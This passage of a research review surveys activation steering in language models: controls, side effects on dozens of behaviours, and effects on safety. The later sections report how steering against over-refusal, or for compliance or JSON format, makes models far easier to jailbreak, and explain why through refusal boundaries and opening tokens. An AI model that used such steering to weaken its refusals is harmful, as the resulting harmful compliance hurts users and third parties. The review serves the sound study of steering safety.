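#### Why shuffled labels are a muddled control

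The count is probably lower for shuffled labels because some vectors built from them still resemble the original vector. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) built 320 shuffled-label vectors as controls for an anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B, and 25.3% of these had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original. At that rate, a set of 20 shuffled vectors would almost always include at least one that strongly resembles the original.

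**Example: shuffling that changes little**

Suppose four contrast pairs give the differences (2,1), (2,−1), (2,1) and (2,−1). Their average, the steering vector, is (2,0). If shuffling reverses only the last pair, its difference becomes (−2,1). The new average is (1,0.5), and its cosine similarity with the original is 0.89. Rescaled to the original length, this control is very nearly the steering vector.

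Using more pairs does not cure this. Let dᵢ be the difference within pair i, and u the direction of the real vector. With random signs, the part of the shuffled average that lies along u has a typical size of rms(dᵢ·u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. The whole shuffled average has a typical length of rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n. Dividing one by the other cancels √n, so the typical size of the cosine is:

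A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

For this vector, A is 0.606, close to the measured spread of 0.577. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing A whenever researchers use shuffled labels, since it takes one line of calculation and no further model runs. About as many shuffled vectors point backwards as forwards, which is why their average effect in Raj's experiment was near zero despite the resemblance.

Luo and colleagues also matched every vector by KL divergence and compared how the effect varied with direction. Random directions, nearly at right angles to the real vector, had 26.5% of its effect on average. Vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real vector had 73% of its effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.9 had 97%. Beating random directions therefore shows that direction matters, but it is poor evidence that a developer has found the one right direction. General disruption also seems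 to contribute more in some set-ups than in others, because Raj's matched random vectors had almost no effect.

#### Correcting the user or opposing the user

A steering vector against sycophancy should make the model correct users who are wrong, but one that makes the model disagree with everyone could score just as well. To tell these effects apart, Luo and colleagues used 64 facts, each presented once by a user who had it wrong and once by a user who had it right. They tested Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored the answers in two ways.

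Steering improved the model's answers to mistaken users in all four combinations. Answers to users who were right stayed as good in only one combination, Qwen3-14B scored on complete answer choices, and got worse in the other three. That decline looks more like general opposition to the user than factual correction. All four would have looked like successes if the evaluation had included only mistaken users.

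The vectors also transferred poorly to new data. On 1,024 claims from a fact-checking collection, steering did not clearly improve the accuracy of any of the three models tested. In Qwen3-14B, it shifted the scores towards the right answers, but rarely by enough to change which answer scored highest.

### Multiple-choice answers and written answers

Most steering research measures behaviour with two-option questions. Raj also had the models write full answers to 24 prompts on each of three behaviours, sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, using the settings chosen at the 3-point limit. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the behaviour in each answer from 0 to 4, without information about which model or setting had produced it.

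| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy as intended in both directions. Refusal fell when Raj steered against it but did not rise when he steered towards it. Steering in either direction made hallucination slightly more common, so a developer who relied on the multiple-choice result to reduce hallucination would have slightly increased it. The same hallucination vectors had worked in seven of eight cases on two-option questions from TruthfulQA, which suggests that the failure came more from the written format than from the unfamiliar questions.

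Some written answers also ran on without ending, a fault that two-option questions cannot show. When Raj steered Llama 3.1 against refusal, 7 of its 24 answers had not ended after 4,096 tokens. The same happened to 5 of 24 when he steered it towards hallucination. Raj removed these prompts before the rating, so the table leaves out some of the worst outcomes.

The scores come from a language model, and Raj did not check them against human ratings. Luo and colleagues did check their own automatic judge, a Gemma model, and its agreement score was 0.562, below the 0.80 they had required in advance. That was a different judge and a different task, but small differences in Raj's table, such as 2.62 versus 2.51 for refusal, deserve little weight.

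Luo and colleagues' human ratings also disagreed with their scored choices, on which steering had seemed to make DeepSeek-V2-Lite merely contrary but Qwen3-14B correct users properly. Three people read short written answers from the two models. Steering raised DeepSeek-V2-Lite's rate of correct facts by 17.2 points when the user was wrong, with no sign of harm when the user was right. Qwen3-14B's rate rose by only 1.6 points, which could be chance. With 64 facts the estimates are rough, but they support testing a correction on the kind of output customers will see.

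### Prompts on which steering fails or reverses

Tan and colleagues showed in 2024 that steering can also have the opposite of its intended effect on individual prompts. How well it worked depended mostly on the behaviour and its dataset, and the same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models they tested.

They also changed the instructions in the prompt after computing the vector. Most vectors still worked, though usually less well. They carried over best where the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is awkward for developers, who usually want to steer a model towards behaviour it does not normally show.

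Raj found a similar loss when sycophancy vectors were used on a new subject. Vectors built from questions about language research and tested on politics, or the reverse, moved answers in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, but only nine of the effects were clear. Among the cases with a clear effect on the original subject, the median share of that effect kept on the new subject was 46.5%. One vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Mistral clearly increased it on political questions.

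#### Better prompts and more data

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether poor training examples explain why steering is unreliable. They compared seven ways of writing the contrast pairs, with and without instructions and worked examples, on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. No format was clearly better than the others. The formats gave quite different vectors, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

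More data would not help much. In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that about 150 contrastive pairs were enough to determine the steering direction for most datasets. Adding more pairs produced nearly the same vector, even for behaviours that the vector steered badly.

#### Disagreement between the contrast pairs

Steering was more likely to succeed when the contrast pairs all differed in much the same direction, because the average difference then represents every pair. When the differences point in many directions, they largely cancel out, and the average suits few of the prompts.

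The lengths of the vectors give a simple measure of this. The average component of the pair differences along the steering vector equals the steering vector's length. Braun found that in the datasets that were easiest to steer, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, so roughly half of it lay along that direction. In the hardest datasets, it was more than four times as long, so less than a quarter did. The rest of each difference varied from pair to pair.

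The second predictor was how well the vector separated the two groups of examples. Braun and colleagues projected every activation onto the line through the two group averages. The groups formed distinct clusters for behaviours that were easy to steer but overlapped for the hard ones. Because of this overlap, a fixed shift that suited one prompt was wrong for another.

Braun concludes that many behaviours are too complicated for one fixed direction. The evidence fits this, but it could also mean that some datasets mix several behaviours under one name. Braun also reports that other directions could completely separate the two groups of examples, even in the hard datasets. This is weak evidence about the model, because there were 1,000 examples and each activation had 4,096 numbers. With more dimensions than examples, some direction will almost always separate the two groups, even if the labels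 are random.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the work to six models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (spread₊ + spread₋)

Here v is the steering vector, and each spread is the total variance of the activations within one group of examples. The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, measured as the change in the model's preference for the target answer per unit of k. The length of v may explain part of this correlation. If the vectors are not normalised, a longer v raises the ratio and also changes the activations more at the same k.

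Bhattarai and Alhanai found further support for the result in artificial activations with a known true direction, where the ratio closely tracked how well the difference in means recovered that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91). A developer can calculate the ratio from the contrast pairs before steering, and a low value is a good reason to try another method. A high value does not guarantee safety, because Bhattarai and Alhanai did not test whether the vectors that steer well also do less damage.

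Even a vector that works well on average can do badly on a minority of prompts. Luo and colleagues' anti-sycophancy vector raised the gap between the right and wrong answers' scores by an average of 4.23, but on at least seven of 128 questions it lowered the gap by 1.5 or more. To test for such cases, they compared the vector's seventh-worst result with those of three kinds of control, and it was not clearly better than any of them. The test may be too weak to detect a modest advantage, though vectors for switching from English to French passed it in two models.

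### Side effects across 23 methods

Raj's experiment used one method, while Yang and colleagues compared 23, including prompts and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Their test suite, SteerScope, measures how clearly a steered answer expresses a chosen concept, along with 11 side effects on fluency, relevance, general ability, bias, truthfulness and safety. It expresses each side effect as a fraction of its full range and averages them, so an overall side-effect score of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points.

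For methods with an adjustable strength, side effects generally grew as the concept became clearer. No method that changes the activations expressed the concept more clearly than a written prompt without also causing more side effects. The strongest learned method, A-PSR, adds a trained vector at every layer and varies its strength by token. In the larger model, it raised concept expression by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2 and increased average side effects by 0.12. It beats prompting on an older benchmark that scores only concept expression, relevance and fluency.

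The result could depend on giving all 11 side effects equal weight, so Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights. For 99.92% of these sets, no method beat prompting on both measures in the larger model. When the weights were concentrated on a few side effects, this was still true for 92% of sets.

The difference in means did worse than most methods that train their vectors. The table shows the smaller model's results, on scales from 0 to 2, for English requests and then for the average of Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

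| Method | Concept gain | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |

In languages other than English, the difference in means had the same effect on the target but more than twice the side effects. A developer who chose a strength using English requests and then checked only that the correction still worked in Korean would miss the extra side effects.

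The comparison may somewhat understate how well the difference in means performs. Yang and colleagues steered layer 20 in both models, to match the layer that several of the learned methods use. That is about halfway through the larger model but three quarters of the way through the smaller one, and other researchers have usually found that middle layers work best. The task also differs from correcting a behaviour such as sycophancy. The model had to work a concept into its answer even where the concept did not belong, which is bound to reduce relevance somewhat with any method.

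Weak steering with some vectors slightly raised the smaller model's accuracy on MMLU, which it was not meant to affect, and reversing those vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss. If the damage came only from disturbing the activations, reversing a vector would make no difference. Some side effects therefore seem to depend on the concept being steered, so a developer cannot measure them once for a model and assume they apply to every vector.

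The 11 measures also ranked the methods differently. The ranking by false refusals of harmless requests was the most distinct, and was weakly or even inversely related to most of the others.

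## How steering one behaviour changes dozens of others

Ability tests measure whether a steered model still gets questions right, but they don't cover changes in how it treats its users, such as giving shorter answers or admitting less doubt. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes by listing 67 behaviours, steering as many of them as they could, and measuring the effect on all the others. The behaviours include asking clarifying questions, using analogies and refusing borderline requests, and they span general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, user support, creative writing and safety.

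### Measuring one side effect

Ong and colleagues used Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-in-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at one middle layer. They kept a vector only if it clearly moved its target behaviour in the right direction. This left 52 steerable behaviours in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen2.5.

The results form a matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each scored one. They computed each cell as follows:

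1. Find the widest range of steering strengths, from negative to positive, at which the text stays fluent.
2. Choose five evenly spaced strengths in that range. At each one, generate four answers to each of 96 prompts, 16 from each of six kinds of request.
3. Have a judge model, Gemma 4 31B, score every answer on the behaviour in that column. Nearly all the behaviours use a scale from 1 to 4.
4. For each prompt, fit a straight line to the 20 scores and take its slope.
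5. Average the 96 slopes and multiply by the width of the range.

The slope for one prompt is:

slope = Σ(k − k̄)s / Σ(k − k̄)²

Here s is the score of an answer, k is the steering strength used to produce it, and k̄ is the average strength. Both sums run over the 20 answers.

**Example: one cell of the matrix**

Suppose the five steering strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average scores for one prompt are 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.3. The slope for that prompt is 0.13. If the slopes for all 96 prompts average 0.08, the cell is 0.08 × 4 = 0.32, which means the score rises by about a third of a point on average between the strongest negative and the strongest positive steering.

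Each model has more than 3,000 cells to test, so at the usual 5% significance level more than 150 could pass by chance. Ong and colleagues therefore divided each average slope by its standard error and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold so that only about 5% of the cells that pass should be false alarms. To pass, an average slope had to be at least roughly 2.3 to 2.4 standard errors from zero. If the slopes in the example had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error would be 0.2/√96, or about 0.02, and the average slope would be 3.9 standard errors from zero, well past the threshold. The researchers treated every cell that failed as zero.

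Steering with a few random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. Rebuilding each matrix from two separate halves of the prompts gave a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.86 between the halves. The broad pattern of side effects is therefore reproducible, though individual cells are less certain.

### How common and how large the side effects are

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant effect. On average, steering one behaviour changed about 22 others in Gemma 3 4B, 32 in Gemma 3 12B and 33 in Qwen2.5 7B. The number varied widely between behaviours. In Gemma 3 4B, steering initiative (offering suggestions the user did not ask for) changed 36 others, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9.

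Most of these effects were small. The median was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, measured from the strongest negative steering to the strongest positive. A developer who steers in one direction from zero would probably see about half of that. But 7% of the significant effects in Gemma 3 4B, and more than a fifth in the other two models, exceeded half a point over the full range. The largest in Gemma 3 4B was a 1.09-point increase in initiative, caused by a vector for explaining policies clearly. The tests used only strengths that kept the text fluent, so a developer could not rely on garbled answers as a warning of these effects.

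The scores rely heavily on the judge model. A second judge from another model family ranked a sample of answers very similarly, with a correlation of 0.93. Human ratings gave weaker support. One of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and only four reached the level of agreement set in advance.

#### Elaborate or terse answers

Many of the side effects belong to one pattern. Ong and colleagues found that a single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix. In such a pattern, each cell is the product of two numbers:

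effect of steering i on j ≈ aᵢbⱼ

The number aᵢ measures how much steering behaviour i makes answers more elaborate or more terse, and bⱼ measures how strongly behaviour j responds to that change. More elaborate answers show more initiative, give more examples and explain more of the background, while terser answers do less of each. Thirty side effects can therefore share this one cause, so a developer can first check whether a vector makes answers more or less elaborate.

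The pattern remained just as strong after the researchers removed the part of each score that answer length could predict, so it does not come only from the judge rewarding longer answers. The judge also does not simply give related behaviours the same score, since the leading pattern in unsteered answers explained only 9% to 10% of the variance.

Checking only for elaboration would still miss a lot, because for roughly half of the significant effects, most of the change came from something else. Effects on safety behaviours mostly fell outside the elaboration pattern in the two Gemma models, though less so in Qwen2.5.

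### Effects that run in opposite directions

In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. This may be because a thorough answer contains more claims that need qualifying, while an answer that spends more words on uncertainty may cover fewer points.

Where two behaviours significantly affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs. Of the 182 pairs with enough data, 174 passed a stricter test that required both effects to hold up.

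A simple linear model can produce this result if the direction that causes a behaviour differs from the direction along which later layers read it.

**Example: opposite effects from two vectors**

Suppose the thoroughness vector is (1,0) and the uncertainty vector is (0,1). Later layers make the answer more thorough when the activation's first number minus its second is high, and make it disclose more uncertainty when the sum of the two numbers is high.

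Adding (1,0) raises both the difference and the sum, so the answer becomes more thorough and discloses more uncertainty. Adding (0,1) raises the sum but lowers the difference, so the answer discloses more uncertainty but becomes less thorough. Each vector has a side effect on the other behaviour, even though the two vectors are at right angles and so have zero similarity.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

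Ong and colleagues used this distinction to predict side effects from the unsteered model. Their method represents the steered behaviour by its vector and the affected behaviour by a linear probe:

1. Collect between about 1,300 and 2,000 ordinary answers, with the judge's scores for all 67 behaviours. Record the activations at the layer to be steered and at another layer four or five layers later.
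2. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones.
3. For each behaviour j, train a probe rⱼ that predicts the judge's score from the later activations.
4. Use W to carry the steering vector vᵢ to the later layer, and apply the probe to the result.

The forecast is:

predicted effect of i on j = (Wvᵢ)·rⱼ

A positive value predicts that steering will strengthen behaviour j, and a negative value that it will weaken it.

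**Example: why the map matters**

Suppose the steering vector is (1, 0), the map turns it into (0.6, 0.8), and the probe for another behaviour is (0.5, −1). The predicted effect is the dot product of the mapped vector and the probe, 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, so steering should weaken that behaviour. Using the original vector instead would give 0.5, which would predict that steering strengthens it.

The test held out each behaviour in turn and forecast its side effects without using its measured results. Scoring covered only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could detect reliably. Among the tenth of cells with the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the sign right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

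These flagged cells included only about a fifth of the largest measured effects. For those effects, the forecast sign was correct at least 90% of the time. The forecast is therefore useful for choosing behaviours to test, but not for ruling any out.

The forecast also does not give calibrated effect sizes. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, while the researchers estimated that measurement noise would limit even a perfect forecast to about 0.8 to 0.9. The size of a side effect depends mostly on how sensitive the affected behaviour is to steering in general. For each vector, the researchers picked the five behaviours that other vectors had changed most, and 42% to 54% of these picks were among that vector's largest effects. Picking five by the forecast gave 25% to 34%. But the better method requires measurements from many other vectors on the same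 model.

For a single correction, the forecast may not save much work. Measuring the full matrix takes about 128,000 steered answers, but measuring one row takes only 1,920 (96 prompts with 20 answers each). The forecast needs about as many answers and only predicts the effects. Forecasting becomes worthwhile when a developer wants to compare many candidate vectors, because the same ordinary answers can be reused for every vector.

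### What vector similarity predicts

A check that takes much less compute is to compare the steering vector with the vectors for other behaviours. If two vectors have a high cosine similarity, steering one behaviour might also strengthen the other. Researchers disagree about how well this works.

Raj tested it on his seven behaviours, steering each one and measuring the other six at seven depths in four models. He took 1,176 measurements, all with an added vector 20% as long as a typical activation. Similarity had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the change in the other behaviour. When he ignored the signs and compared only the sizes, the correlation fell to 0.04, which is indistinguishable from chance. Similarity therefore gave some information about the direction of a side effect but almost none about its size.

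Ong and colleagues reached a similar result with many more behaviours. Plain cosine similarity explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in held-out effects in the three models. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23%, which slightly overstates its accuracy because they chose the best version for each model after seeing the results.

They attribute the failure to asymmetry. The similarity between A and B is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict effects with opposite signs. This is true but explains only part of the problem. If 26% of mutually affecting pairs have opposite signs, a symmetric measure must get one of the two signs wrong in each of those pairs, or 13% of all the signs, but it could still get the other 87% right.

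Similarity did better at predicting signs alone. Among the tenth of cells where it predicted the largest effects, it got 66%, 75% and 67% of the signs right, two to four points below the forecast, a gap that could be chance. The forecast's clearer advantages are that it ranks the side effects better and covers behaviours without a working vector.

#### Similarity to the refusal direction

Studies disagree most sharply about how steering affects safety. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards and away from nine behaviours, including sycophancy and openness. They compared each vector with the model's refusal direction and measured how fast the attack success rate changed with steering strength. Attacks succeeded more often when the vector pointed away from refusal and less often when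 it pointed towards it.

Ong and colleagues instead compared similarity with the change in the judge's refusal score. If similarity works, it should correlate negatively with attack success and positively with refusal.

| Vectors compared | Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two behaviours (Raj) | Change in the other behaviour | 0.29 |
| Two behaviours (Raj) | Size of that change, ignoring sign | 0.04 |
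| Behaviour and refusal (Li and colleagues) | Change in attack success, five models | −0.92 to −0.95 |
| Behaviour and refusal (Li and colleagues) | Change in attack success, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.15 |
| Behaviour and refusal (Ong and colleagues) | Change in refusal score, three models | −0.11 to −0.22 |

The rows for Li and colleagues come from their main test, in which the attacker tells the model to begin its reply with a given sentence. Qwen2.5 3B was an exception only in that test. Its correlation was −0.82 with unmodified harmful requests and −0.94 with a prompt that forbids refusals.

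One likely reason for the conflict is that the two groups tested different kinds of prompts. Li and colleagues used only harmful requests, whereas Ong and colleagues averaged the refusal score over all 96 prompts, only 16 of which were borderline requests. Refusal rarely arises when a user wants help with code or a short story, so the average could hide a real change. The choice of models doesn't explain the conflict, because both groups tested Qwen2.5 7B.

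The two studies also derived their refusal directions differently. Li and colleagues computed several candidates from harmful and harmless requests and chose the one that best controlled refusal. Ong and colleagues built their refusal direction the same way as their other behaviour vectors, so it may have captured refusal less precisely.

However, the strong correlations are based on only nine vectors per model, which fell into two groups, one aligned with refusal and one opposed to it. The correlations may partly reflect the contrast between the groups, and similarity might be much less useful for ranking vectors within a group or for vectors nearly at right angles to refusal.

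The results support using a steering vector's similarity to a well-tested refusal direction as a warning sign. A vector that clearly points against that direction probably makes the model easier to attack. A similarity near zero does not show that a vector is safe, so a developer should still measure attack success with steering on.

### Changes in social behaviour and values

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured fewer behaviours but compared five steering methods. They steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, and tested them on 18 datasets in nine areas. They summarised the side effects as the root mean square of the changes in the areas they had not steered:

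side effects = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

The root-mean-square change counts improvements as well as losses. If three scores change by 10, −10 and 0 percentage points, it is 8.2 points, although the average change is zero.

Steering changed social behaviour and moral or political judgement most. The average side effect in these two areas exceeded 10 points in Llama 3.1 8B and reached about 5 points in the other models, while reasoning changed by less than 2 points. The social tests covered flattery, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and encouraging users to keep talking.

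Siu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in their main reasoning tests and limited answers to 64 tokens, so their reasoning result doesn't rule out losses on long answers like those Raj found in mathematics. They also rejected any setting with a KL divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions. Without that filter, steering against refusal and hallucination often had more than twice the side effects.

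The same correction could have opposite side effects in different models, so a developer who checked one model could not assume that another would respond the same way. Steering against answers that contradict a supplied text made Gemma 2 2B agree more with left-leaning political statements and Llama 3.1 8B agree more with right-leaning ones. Across the experiments on hallucination, the political shifts ranged from 28% leftward to 25% rightward.

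The side effects also depended on the steering method. Siu and colleagues tried to reduce unsupported factual claims in Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. Contrastive Activation Addition, which uses the difference in mean activations, also made the model contradict supplied texts more often, while using the direction along which the activations varied most made these contradictions less frequent.

Conditional steering generally reduced the side effects without weakening the correction. It did worse for bias. The harmless requests used to set the threshold were too similar to the bias questions, so the test switched steering on too often.

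These figures are rough, especially for social behaviour. Each of those tests had only about 110 prompts, and the judge's ratings matched people's only moderately, so Siu and colleagues advise reading the results as trends. The refusal experiments removed a safeguard, as an attacker might, so their results may not hold when a developer steers towards caution.

#### Reducing one social bias

Bias is a useful test because a correction can improve the main score and still fail. Siu and colleagues found that using conditional steering to make Qwen2.5 7B rely less on stereotypes could also make it worse at rejecting openly toxic statements about social groups. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) similarly reports that methods aimed at one kind of bias often made others worse on StereoSet, a test of stereotypes.

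*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared steering against social bias in pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, and in fine-tuned ones. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. This difference did not show up in aggregate scores.

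Raedler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, so unrelated behaviours overlap more. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but the result matters for deployed assistants because nearly all of them are fine-tuned. Their developers would need to check both whether the bias score had improved and which outputs steering had made less likely.

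## When steering weakens safety, and how it can be repaired

A steered model can keep its abilities and still refuse plainly harmful requests, yet become much easier to attack. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, found this in four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models to reduce over-refusal, such as refusing to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In most cases, checking that the steered model still refused harmful requests would not have revealed the problem.

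### Three tests of specificity

Goyal and Daumé use "specificity" to mean that steering changes the target behaviour and nothing else. They test it in three ways:

- **General specificity** is whether unrelated abilities survive. They measured this with MMLU, GSM8K and a test of fluency.
- **Control specificity** is whether a closely related behaviour stays the same. When the target is over-refusal, the related behaviour is refusing harmful requests.
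- **Robust specificity** is whether the related behaviour also survives unusual inputs. Here, they combined the harmful requests with adversarial prompts.

They reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Only two covered control specificity, one of them only in part, and none tested robust specificity.

They then compared five ways of steering:

- **Difference in means** adds the usual steering vector.
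- **Linear probe** trains a classifier to tell the two groups of examples apart, and adds the direction that the classifier uses.
- **Supervised steering vector** trains the vector itself to make the wanted answers more likely.
- **ReFT-r1** combines the training goals of the probe and the supervised vector, and sets the strength from the current activation.
- **Partial orthogonalisation** computes one direction for false refusals and another for justified ones. It takes out part of what they share, then removes the remaining false-refusal direction from the activations.

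All five versions included some protection for justified refusals. Partial orthogonalisation has this built in. For the other four, Goyal and Daumé added harmful requests paired with refusals to the examples of wanted behaviour. They also chose the steering strength that best separated compliance with harmless requests from compliance with harmful ones.

Each cell in the table gives the score before and after steering with the difference in means. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, classified answers to harmful requests as safe or unsafe.

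| Model | Complied with harmless requests | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe under adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, compliance with harmless requests rose by 0.08. Safety on plain harmful requests fell by 0.04, which was not statistically significant. Safety under adversarial prompts fell by 0.28, as the share of unsafe answers rose from 45% to 73%. It fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, by 0.05 to 0.30. General abilities were mostly preserved, and the only significant losses came from the supervised steering vector in Qwen2.5-7B.

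Steering lowered the safety score by 0.04 on plain harmful requests and by 0.28 under adversarial prompts, which makes its effect look more selective than it was. On plain harmful requests, the odds of a safe answer fell from about 32 to 1 to 13 to 1, a factor of 2.4. Under adversarial prompts, they fell from 1.2 to 0.37, a factor of 3.3. The factor of 2.4 is rough because that change was not statistically significant. Still, an unsteered model refuses plain harmful requests so reliably that its odds of a safe answer can fall substantially while its score barely changes.

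### Why adversarial prompts expose the damage

To look for an explanation, Goyal and Daumé plotted activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B along the two directions in which they varied most. Harmful requests with adversarial prompts lay much closer to the harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. A vector that pushes activations towards compliance therefore also pushes these adversarial requests towards it.

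**Example: two requests that steering cannot separate**

Suppose a model refuses when one number in its activation is above 1. A plain harmful request scores 4, the harmless question about a prop knife scores 1.3, and a disguised harmful request scores 1.2. The unsteered model refuses all three.

Steering lowers the number by 0.4, so the scores become 3.6, 0.9 and 0.8. The model still refuses the plain harmful request and now answers the question about the knife, as intended, but it also answers the disguised harmful request. Any shift large enough to allow the question about the knife also allows the disguised request.

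This would explain why the protective examples, which contained only plain harmful requests, helped so little. The difference in means cut Llama-3.1-8B's safety under adversarial prompts by 0.28 with or without them. Adding adversarial prompts to the examples might work better, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the benefit may not extend to new attacks. Their plots show only two dimensions out of thousands, so other directions may still separate disguised requests from harmless ones.

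The problem also occurs when steering behaviours other than refusal. Goyal and Daumé steered the models to trust a supplied text when it contradicted what they remembered, which should reduce one kind of hallucination. For example, if the text names the wrong winner of a 1994 basketball championship, the model should give that answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with the difference in means raised the share of answers that followed the text by 0.17, from 0.35. Without a supplied text, the share of correct answers fell by only 0.01, from 0.49.

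They then supplied a text that was on the same topic but did not answer the question, such as one about the 1996 championship. Accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.25, and in Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 0.25 to 0.04. The vector made the models rely more on any text they were given, relevant or not, much as the over-refusal vector made them comply more with any request that looked harmless.

### Steering for compliance or format

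A vector against over-refusal has an obvious connection to safety. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, also tested one that seems to have none. They steered three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in two ways, using only harmless training examples:

- The compliance vector came from 100 ordinary instructions, each paired with a short refusal and a short helpful opening. They added it at nine layers.
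- The JSON vector came from 400 instructions, written with and without a request for JSON, a text format that software can read. They added it at one layer.

The compliance vector cut Gemma 7B's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised Llama 2 7B's rate of valid JSON from 61% to 74%.

Both vectors also made the models less safe. On 400 harmful requests with no adversarial prompts, the compliance vector raised Llama 3 8B's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%. Llama 3 8B had refused only 2% of harmless requests before steering, so the developer would have had little to gain. The JSON vector raised Llama 2 7B's rate from 0% to 11.5%. Under an automated attack, the same model's rate rose from 77% to 95% with the compliance vector and to about 89% with the JSON vector. The version of *Steering Externalities* accepted at ICML 2026 adds vectors for truthfulness and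 reasoning, and reports that they weaken safety too.

The evidence that steering weakens safety is stronger for the compliance vector than for the JSON vector. On another set of harmful requests, Xiong and colleagues measured refusals with two automatic judges, whose results differed widely. The unsteered Llama 3 8B's refusal rate was 25% by one judge and 86% by the other. The compliance vector lowered these rates to 11% and 30%. The JSON vector lowered them by only 2 or 3 points in this model, and by between 4 and 15 points in the other two.

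Some of the damage may not depend on what the vector represents. According to *The Rogue Scalpel*, steering in a random direction can raise the rate of harmful compliance from 0% to 1–13%. The 11.5% for JSON steering falls within that range, although the experiments differ too much for a direct comparison. A format vector could therefore weaken refusals just by disturbing the activations.

#### The first few tokens

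Xiong and colleagues think the damage happens mostly at the start of the answer. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer splits into two parts:

P(answer | request) = P(opening | request) × P(rest | request, opening)

Safety training may mainly affect the opening of a response. A model that begins with an apology usually goes on to refuse, and otherwise it usually answers. A vector that makes the model less likely to open with a refusal can then change the whole response.

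**Example: a change in the opening alone**

Suppose a model opens with a refusal for 98% of harmful requests and never gives a harmful answer after doing so. After any other opening, it gives a harmful answer 90% of the time. Its attack success rate is 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.8%.

If steering lowers the share of refusing openings to 60%, the rate becomes 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. Nothing after the opening has changed.

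To test this, they took 125 harmful answers written by another model and measured the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models at each token. The divergence was highest in the first few tokens, then fell quickly and levelled off. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because both kinds of steering would change the first tokens anyway. The compliance vector came from a contrast between openings, and a JSON answer has to begin differently from an ordinary one.

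They also plotted the activations at layer 30. The compliance vector moved 60.8% of harmful requests to the harmless side of a boundary, and the JSON vector moved 58.2%. But in Llama 3 8B, the model they plotted layer by layer, the compliance vector weakened refusals far more than the JSON vector did. Crossing that boundary is therefore a poor guide to how much safety the model has lost. Xiong and colleagues describe the plots as only illustrative.

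#### Adding safety examples to the vector

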